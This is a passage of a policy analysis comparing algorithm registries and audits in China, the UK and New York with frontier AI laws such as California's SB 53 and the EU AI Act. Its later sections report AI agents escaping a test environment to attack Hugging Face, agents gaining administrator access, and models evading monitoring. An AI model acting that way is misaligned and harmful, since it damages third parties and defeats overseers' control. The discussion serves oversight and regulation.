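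Filing also begins only when a company offers a service to the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. ChinaTalk lists internal company systems, non-public research (including military work) and overseas operations as outside the filing system, and Latham & Watkins expect the companion rules not to cover internal and research use either. A Chinese developer could therefore use its most capable model for months to write code or design the next model without filing anything. The filing system would not cover dangers that arise during that period, such as theft of the model or an agent acting against instructions.

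The AI ethics review measures, which Chinese regulators issued on 20 March 2026, do apply earlier in development. They cover scientific research and technological development that may pose ethical risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Organisations doing such work must set up ethics committees to review it. Some high-risk projects, which Latham & Watkins summarises as those that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, also need an outside expert review. An ethics committee could ask about weapons or loss of control before a model is finished. But its members work for or with the developer, and the measures do not give the CAC a test account for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

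## The UK's register of government algorithms: publication without enforcement

The British government publishes far more about each algorithm on its register than the CAC does, but nobody outside the organisation that writes an entry has to check it, and there is no legal penalty for a false or missing one. The British register also covers tools that public bodies use, while China's covers services that companies offer.

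The register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing an algorithm. The government first published the standard in November 2021. The year before, an algorithm that estimated grades for students who could not sit exams because of COVID-19 had unfairly favoured private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses that episode to explain why governments need such a standard.

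### What a record contains

Public bodies are meant to record any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly. This definition is broad enough to include tools that follow fixed rules, which make up about a tenth of those recorded. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) even registered a chatbot that answers its own staff's HR questions, because the government encourages organisations to register a tool when in doubt.

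Each record has a first tier that gives a short overview and a second that explains how the tool works, what data it uses, who makes the final decision, and what could go wrong. Pi and colleagues report that during the pilot officials published only the first tier and meant to share the second on request. Both now appear by default, though Pi and colleagues could not establish why the policy changed. Anyone can search the full records by organisation, function or region and sign up for email alerts, whereas searching the CAC's new site leads to a short public extract.

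A named senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate. The organisation must update a record after a "substantive" change, but it decides which changes are substantive. It has no deadline for the update, whereas Chinese companies have ten working days.

### From six records to 125

Few organisations used the standard while it was voluntary. Pi and colleagues count fewer than ten records in 2022. In February 2024, the government announced that all central departments would have to use it, according to the official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous twelve months, which leaves six from the first two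 and a half years. Pi and colleagues found about eighty later in 2025, and the OECD article gives 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

The requirement to publish records is government policy with no statute behind it, and Pi and colleagues found no formal consequence for ignoring it. The one source of pressure is funding. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that a team seeking money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Chinese app stores work similarly when they ask for a filing number, since they also control something the applicant needs. But the UK team only has to promise a record, and the condition may never apply to a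 tool that needs no new money.

Murray also acknowledged that the government keeps no central tally of the AI tools it uses, so the share covered by the 125 records is unknown. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year, and describes the result as a full picture of central government services. That picture includes only the tools that departments found, and it leaves out arm's-length bodies, the public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began a campaign to help those bodies list their tools.

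### A police tool that stopped, and a record that did not change

The record for DARAT, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool, is long, frank and out of date. In *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police*, the two forces describe software that would grade each report of domestic abuse as standard, medium or high risk, based on what it predicted would happen over the following year. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forces built it from incidents between March 2017 and March 2020 and two years of police history on each victim and suspect. A supervising officer would see the grade and make the decision, though the forces expected to require stronger evidence from an officer who wanted to lower a grade.

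DASH, the 27-question checklist that officers already use, graded 46.83 percent of cases correctly by DARAT's definitions of the three grades. The first version of DARAT did 20 percentage points better, so it still misgraded about one case in three. The forces also report that DARAT was nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to high-harm outcomes, but they omit DASH's own rate, which makes the comparison hard to use. If DASH had identified 10 of every 100 cases that ended in serious harm, DARAT would identify almost 30, but if DASH had identified 30, DARAT would identify almost 90.

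The record lists 46 risks. Pi and colleagues call them "risk factors", meaning ways the tool itself could fail or do damage, such as biased police data or officers following a grade against their own better judgement. The forces propose a remedy for nearly all of them. One problem they had not solved is that a good prediction can spoil the data for the next model. If police protect a victim after a high-risk grade and no violence follows, the grade looks like a false alarm. The forces wrote that they would have to solve this before using any model live.

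The forces had also not finished assessing DARAT's impact. A data protection assessment was under way, and they promised an algorithmic impact assessment and an equality assessment after the design was complete and before the tool went into use. The fields for the description and date of these assessments contain only "N/A". Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had added neither the assessments nor any other update. The researchers learned from a 2025 Amnesty International UK report on algorithms in policing that DARAT was on hold by then.

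The missing assessments do not break the forces' promise, because the forces tied them to a launch that had not happened. The more serious fault is that the DARAT page still describes the project as in development, and its only date is 29 February 2024. Pi and colleagues list examples of changes that may call for an update under the ATRS guidance, including moving a pilot into full use, adding new data and altering the process around the tool. They do not list stopping work.

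The forces may not have been required to file. Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the standard as mandatory for central departments and relevant arm's-length bodies and as best practice for everyone else. Police forces appear to be in the second group, even though a wrong grade from their software could leave someone in danger.

### Transparency for show

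Some critics cited by Pi and colleagues call algorithm registers "transparency theater", in which governments appear open without giving people enough information to understand or challenge a decision. They argue that entries are usually too general to be useful, and that a register may win a government trust it has not earned.

DARAT's record answers part of this criticism. It gives readers far more detail to question than Weibo's one-line formula, and in it the forces disclose weaknesses that a company would probably keep to itself. Amnesty also used the register in its investigation. But the accuracy figures rest on police files that outsiders cannot open, and nobody outside the two forces was responsible for checking that the record was still current. A campaigner could use the Freedom of Information Act to request a table of predicted and actual grades, which would show how many high-harm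 cases each method missed without naming anyone, but the campaigner would still have to do the checking.

Official reviews have dealt more with the standard than with individual records. DSIT reviewed the template with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre for AI expertise, and according to the OECD article, the government is considering the recommendations for a future update. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analysed published records to evaluate whether they increase public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results. Trust is a doubtful measure, since a reassuring record can raise it even if the record is false. Asking people to read a record and then answer factual questions about the tool would be a better test of understanding.

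In 2022, a House of Lords committee proposed a more direct remedy, with regular reviews of the entries and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The link to funding partly addresses missing records, but there is still no routine review.

### New York's rule for private employers

New York City has tried requiring private companies to publish information about their algorithms. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias by sex and race every year, post the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

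The main result is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If software passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts 0.7 has complied, but a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence in court.

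Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from an applicant's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers had checked the students' finds and written to the employers, the totals were:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
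|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a way the researchers considered compliant with the law. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of people without degrees, such as shops and warehouses. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

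Wright and colleagues show why nobody can know whether the roughly 95 percent of employers without a report broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. The city's definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's score, so two companies with identical software can have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing document does not show whether an employer complied. The British register has the same weakness, since a department without a record may have no tool, an exempt tool or one it has overlooked.

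The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that test. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The study cannot prove that companies hid bad results, but they had a reason to, since a discrimination case could cost much more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

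### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit found that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

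The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, in matters such as the auditor's independence and the data behind the results. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Companies that had published nothing would have been harder to check, because the department would have had to ask them what software they used.

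In reply, the department denied evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 that the auditors had identified. Its approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

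### Who receives, who checks and what follows

| | Who receives the information | Who verifies it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, ordinary filing | The regulator; the public sees an extract | Officials check completeness and may inspect | A correction order, then a fine of up to 100,000 yuan; some app stores refuse unfiled apps |
| China, large-model filing | The regulator; the public sees that a service passed | Officials test the model | The service cannot launch |
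| UK register | Everyone | The organisation's own senior official; nobody outside is required to, though anyone can try | New funding may depend on a promise to publish; no penalty for a false or stale record |
| New York hiring law | Applicants and the public | An auditor the employer hires; the city, mostly after complaints | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

On paper, New York's fine is heavier than China's for an ordinary filing, and after ten days it reaches the Provisions' maximum of about US$15,000. But an employer in New York can start using hiring software without showing anyone a document, while a Chinese developer may need a filing number before an app store will list its product. That may explain much of the difference between China's thousands of filings and New York's 18 audit reports. The figures can't be compared as rates because nobody knows how many companies were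 required to publish in either place.

The contrast with Britain also cannot show that Chinese enforcement produces truer disclosures, because no published study has compared a sample of entries in either register with the systems they describe. A government department also faces different pressures from a company when deciding what to publish. It answers to Parliament, must respond to freedom of information requests, and usually has no competitor that might copy its software. If ByteDance had to publish records in the British format, it might write them as vaguely as it could. China's registry covers services that companies offer to the public, so it does not test how openly Chinese police would describe a tool like DARAT.

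New York offers a rough way to separate the effect of weak checking from the difference between governments and companies, because private employers and public agencies there both left gaps in what outsiders could learn. Smart Cities Dive reported that a follow-up audit by the Comptroller found city agencies were not clearly disclosing their use of AI to the public or even to the city's technology office. Britain could run a cleaner test by choosing 20 records at random each year, comparing them with the departments' internal documents and publishing the errors. If mistakes became rarer in departments that expected a check, that would be evidence from within one government that verification improves accuracy, without the differences that complicate the comparison with China.

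## Which mechanisms could be used for frontier AI models

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A regulator could get to know the products and staff of every such company, which the CAC can hardly do for the thousands of organisations in its algorithm registry.

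The risks also start before a service launches. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, running on experimental models, took part over roughly two and a half days. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A duty that begins at launch would have covered neither case.

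An official with Weibo's figures could recalculate its trending list in a spreadsheet, but nobody can do the same for a frontier model, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values and on the tools and instructions it has at the time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that AI systems will sometimes try to break out of their test environments, and that the July attack was the first very big example. A useful disclosure would therefore focus more on test results and conditions than on how the model works.

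### The laws already in place

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that helps them comply with the Act.

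| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public receives | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | The company's safety protocols | A list of the models concerned |
| What officials receive | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documentation, incident reports and, under the code, a report on each model |
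| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.01 percent of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million. California's maximum is still about 70 times the maximum fine under the Provisions.

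In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer not to follow its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

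After the attack on Hugging Face, the state decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the local news site Mission Local. Under the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned values) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, apparently met none of these tests.

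OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. The caption of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law sets penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, and an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

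The EU has more power but has used it less. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the Commission's authority (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

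### A filing number before launch

The best-supported lesson from China is that companies file when app stores or officials would otherwise keep them off the market. This evidence doesn't show whether what they file is true.

For frontier models, the check would have to come earlier than it does in China, where a developer may use an unreleased model internally for months without filing. SB 53 has a similar gap, because the report on a new model isn't due until the company "deploys" it, which means making it available to a third party. But the law already treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model that will cross the compute threshold, so a legislature could require a filing at that point without creating a new legal category.

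Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach 10^25 training operations, the level at which the law presumes "systemic risk". This is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, the nearest European equivalent of China's algorithm registry. The developer can continue training without the Commission's permission.

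*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for national registries that would record a frontier model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data used to train it. It would enforce registration mainly through court orders and a rule that other companies may use only registered models, with fines in some cases. China applies similar pressure by making generative apps display the filing number of the model they run on. Limiting companies to registered models should work well for frontier developers, who sell to thousands of businesses, many through a few cloud companies that could check a number as easily as an app store does.

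A rule about customers doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research. It also comes too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because withdrawing the registration number doesn't remove copies that people already have.

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, later advised California on proposals that go further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026), the state recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also wants the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are still only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according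 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A public page beside a confidential file

Weibo's filing has a public sentence about the formula and a much longer file for officials. SB 53 already divides information similarly. The public gets a report with each new model, including summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

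SB 53's confidential reporting is weaker than its public disclosure. China's registry form has fields for training data, model logic and a full self-assessment, while California's officials receive a summary that the company writes, every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule that the company chooses. SB 53 itself gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to request the test results behind the summary.

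The lawsuit against OpenAI indicates how much a summary can leave out. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most. California's Attorney General had to open an investigation and issue subpoenas to learn the number, and complains that OpenAI replied largely with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's answer that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with the state. A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding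 Transparency From OpenAI*).

The confidential file would be more useful if it centered on a list of every loss of control in testing, with dates and logs, rather than a summary. Publishing the number of entries would let outsiders see when a company has publicly described fewer incidents than it recorded.

SB 53 handles omissions better than China's registry does. A Chinese company writes its public text separately from its file, so a reader can't tell where the two differ. Under SB 53, a developer that removes information from a published document has to describe what kind it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could later compare the two versions.

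From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will also publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. There are so few developers that their identities will be hard to hide. If the report lists two cyber incidents in a year when newspapers covered one company's agents breaking into a database, readers will guess that company was involved, and officials may respond by publishing less.

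### Templates by type of system

The CAC has seven self-assessment templates, sorted by what an algorithm does. This sorting doesn't work for a frontier model, because one model may write code, answer medical questions and run hundreds of agents in a laboratory.

Pi and colleagues describe a more useful division within the Chinese system, in which the ordinary filing covers a service and its effects on users, while the large-model filing covers the model itself, including its training data and how controllable it is. A frontier developer could likewise submit one assessment of what the model can do and a shorter one for each way of using it, because a public chatbot, an internal coding agent with access to company servers, and a set of downloadable weights carry very different risks even if the model is identical.

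SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities and secures unreleased weights, but it provides no template and leaves the content to the company. The problem, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows, is that a company that writes the rule also gets to interpret it first, and an outside group that reads it differently has no standard to appeal to.

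Under California's recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Part of the system this requires is already in law. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In what appears to be an earlier version of SB 813, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, a commission would write minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards based on emerging good practice, and could suspend auditors.

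Companies filling in a fixed template will also concentrate on the risks it lists. China's 2025 standard lists 31 risks but leaves out weapons and loss of control. A template for frontier models would need regular revision and an open question at the end about any serious risk the form had missed.

### Ten working days to report a change

Chinese companies have ten working days to report changes, but there is little public evidence of how well they meet this deadline. A filing as vague as Weibo's also leaves them little to report.

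Two weeks would be a reasonable time to update a description of a frontier model, but it is far too long for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face in July was over in less than three days. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report and 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify for reporting there than in California, if the EU's AI Act applies to testing at all.

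All of these deadlines share a weakness, which is that they start only when the company finds out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later. A company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report, so a reporting deadline needs a separate duty to monitor.

Changes that cause no incident are harder to define. SB 53 calls for a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but lets the company explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. The duty to report should instead follow from events that an inspector can recognise, such as giving a model internet access or raising the number of agents that may run at once from 100 to 1,000. A jump of ten percentage points on an agreed test of hacking ability could also count, even if the developer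 used very little extra computing power.

### Self-assessment and the penalty for false statements

Chinese regulators appear never to have publicly punished a false filing about a feed or a ranking, probably in part because vague filings are hard to disprove.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a company's models. Unlike the Provisions, it also punishes large developers for breaking promises in their own frameworks. A company can therefore be fined for leaving out a specific safeguard it committed to, which gives it a perverse incentive to commit to as little as possible. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is fair to engineers who turn out to be wrong about a new technology, but it further reduces the legal risk of making vague claims.

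To be enforceable, a self-assessment would have to contain claims that someone could disprove. For example, an inspector could check the claim that "with its safeguards removed, the model completed 17 of the 40 tasks in the state's hacking test between 2 and 6 March", whereas "we tested the model extensively for cyber risks" is too vague to disprove.

Staff can also expose a false statement. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that AI agents had disabled their monitoring would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Provisions allow anyone to report a violation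 but don't protect staff who do.

### An off switch

The recommendation opt-out is the Chinese mechanism least suited to frontier AI models. It lets people decline something an app does to them, and even there, nobody outside the companies knows how many people use it. An opt-out also can't protect people who don't use the model. Hugging Face, for example, was not a user of the experimental models that attacked it, so it had no way to opt out.

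A narrower opt-out is still worth having. China's 2025 standard requires chatbots to let users opt out of having their data used for training. This option protects privacy and is easy to test.

For dangerous behaviour, someone other than the user has to be able to switch the model off. California's recommendations would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting a model down, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Meta's unprofiled feed in Europe, which kept reverting to the profiled version, suggests how such a power could fail. A company might stop its main system while copies of an agent kept running on rented servers, and stopping 99 percent of 700 agents would still leave seven running.

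Regular drills would show whether the procedure worked. An official would choose the moment, order the company to halt every agent running on a given model, and record how long it took and how many agents were still active ten minutes later. The state's power to turn off a model also needs limits, because hospitals or banks may depend on that model.

### Who checks

All of these mechanisms depend on somebody comparing what a company discloses with what it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and government bodies test the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as an application of this approach. Singer and colleagues consider the verification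 part unfinished, and say that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the state.

Some companies have voluntarily begun to give outsiders access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

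| Check | Who does it | What they can examine | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, ordinary filing | CAC officials | The documents, for completeness | A number and a short text |
| China, large-model filing | Officials with test accounts | The documents and the model's answers | The service's name |
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Much of what an employee can see | Reports that Anthropic can redact narrowly but not veto |
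| OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Whatever each one's agreed scope allows | Reports that OpenAI can redact and ask to delay |

Access to a company's internal data has already produced a finding that a completeness check could not. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used such data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No published Chinese case shows officials publicly correcting a company's self-assessment in this way.

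The same work shows the limits just as clearly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may well be a good reason, but readers must trust METR's conclusion without being able to examine its main support. The redaction would matter much less if a regulator received the full text, but neither agreement appears to require that.

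The companies also chose to let these evaluators in. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiner away, an AI company with no legal duty to admit evaluators could presumably end the arrangement after a damaging report. New York's bias audits show the danger of letting companies choose their own auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 could make assessors more independent because the state would set standards for them. EU law goes further. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

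The CAC's one advantage over METR is that it can keep a chatbot off the market, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The obvious way to combine them is for an evaluator with METR's access to report in full to an official with the CAC's power to block a release.

### One imagined model, filed twice

The table below shows a hypothetical filing for "Larkspur 2", a frontier model, under a law that would combine the better parts of the Chinese and American systems. All the details are made up. The public entry would fit on one page.

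| Field | Public entry | Confidential file | Could an outsider check the public entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, filing number, released 14 April | Name and phone number of the official responsible | Yes |
| Permitted uses | Coding and office work; no help with weapons | Full list of blocked requests, with error rates | Yes, by using the model |
| Training | More than 10^26 operations | 3.1 × 10^26, with data-centre records and data sources | Only by rough estimate |
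| Hacking ability | "High": solves 25 to 50 percent of the state's test | 17 of 40 tasks without safeguards, with logs of each attempt | Partly; outsiders can test only the version with safeguards |
| Internal use | 11 weeks before release, up to 2,000 agents at once | What the agents could access, and who approved it | No |
| Loss of control in testing | 3 incidents | Dates, logs, systems the agents reached | Only if a victim speaks up |
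| Outside evaluation | Evaluator's name, six weeks of access, two redactions | The full report | Yes, by asking the evaluator |
| Shutdown drill | All agents stopped within 9 minutes | Record of the drill | No |
| Latest change | 9 June: gained web access | Test results before and after | Partly; the feature is visible, the results are not |

An outsider could confirm three of the nine public entries and could partly check or only estimate three more. The remaining three, about what happens inside the company, are almost entirely closed to outsiders, and they concern the kind of danger that appeared in July. Publishing more fields would do little to change this, and officials, evaluators or staff would have to check those three entries.

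Such checks need not be large. Suppose the developer had cheated, and Larkspur 2 had really solved 27 of the 40 hacking tasks, so that ten of the 23 tasks in the "failed" column were false entries. An inspector who picked five of those 23 at random and read the logs would miss all ten false entries with a probability of

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20 × 19) ≈ 0.04

After reading five logs, the inspector would have a 96 percent chance of catching the company. If only two entries were false, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, and the inspector would need to read more logs. Both figures assume that the logs are genuine. To check for forged logs, the inspector could rerun the same tasks, but a single difference would not prove forgery, because models don't always give the same result twice.

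A completeness check would have accepted the false file at once, since every field contained something.

### Objections

**Political control.** The most serious objection to copying the large-model filing is that a government able to hold back dangerous models can also hold back models it dislikes. Chinese officials test chatbots first of all for political content. The risk depends heavily on how tightly the law defines what officials may refuse. China's test for who must file is undefined, while SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to mass casualties or enormous damage involving weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model that evades control. It also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. A power to refuse release on those grounds alone, with written reasons, a deadline for the decision and an appeal to a court, would be very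 different from Chinese practice. Officials could still use it to apply informal pressure, but publishing the number of refusals and delays would make that easier to notice.

A confidential file on several frontier models would attract spies and criminals. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on companies' internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know, but that rule does not stop a hacker. The most dangerous material, such as model weights or working attack code, should therefore stay on the company's premises, where inspectors could examine it. Companies are not perfectly secure either, and the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to its critical systems.

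**Slower release.** China's large-model filing takes months, and Bit Wise suggested that the process might push some Chinese companies towards business customers, or towards launching abroad while they wait. A frontier developer could likewise release first wherever the rules were lighter. Delay can also reduce safety, for instance if it holds up a model that finds software flaws before attackers do. The delay should be shorter if evaluators work with the company during training instead of starting at the end, and security fixes could be released first and reviewed afterwards. Singer and colleagues warn more broadly that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. That is a reason to begin with reporting and inspection, and to require approval only for models that cross a defined danger threshold.

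**Regulators without expertise.** The doubts about the CAC's technical skill would apply to other regulators too. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was also struggling with the number of filings and was considering full checks for high-risk models only. Volume would be a much smaller problem with frontier models because there are so few, but skill would be a bigger one because the companies can pay far more than a state agency. The career moves listed in the Carnegie report give a fair picture of this competition for staff. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential files under SB 53. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI.
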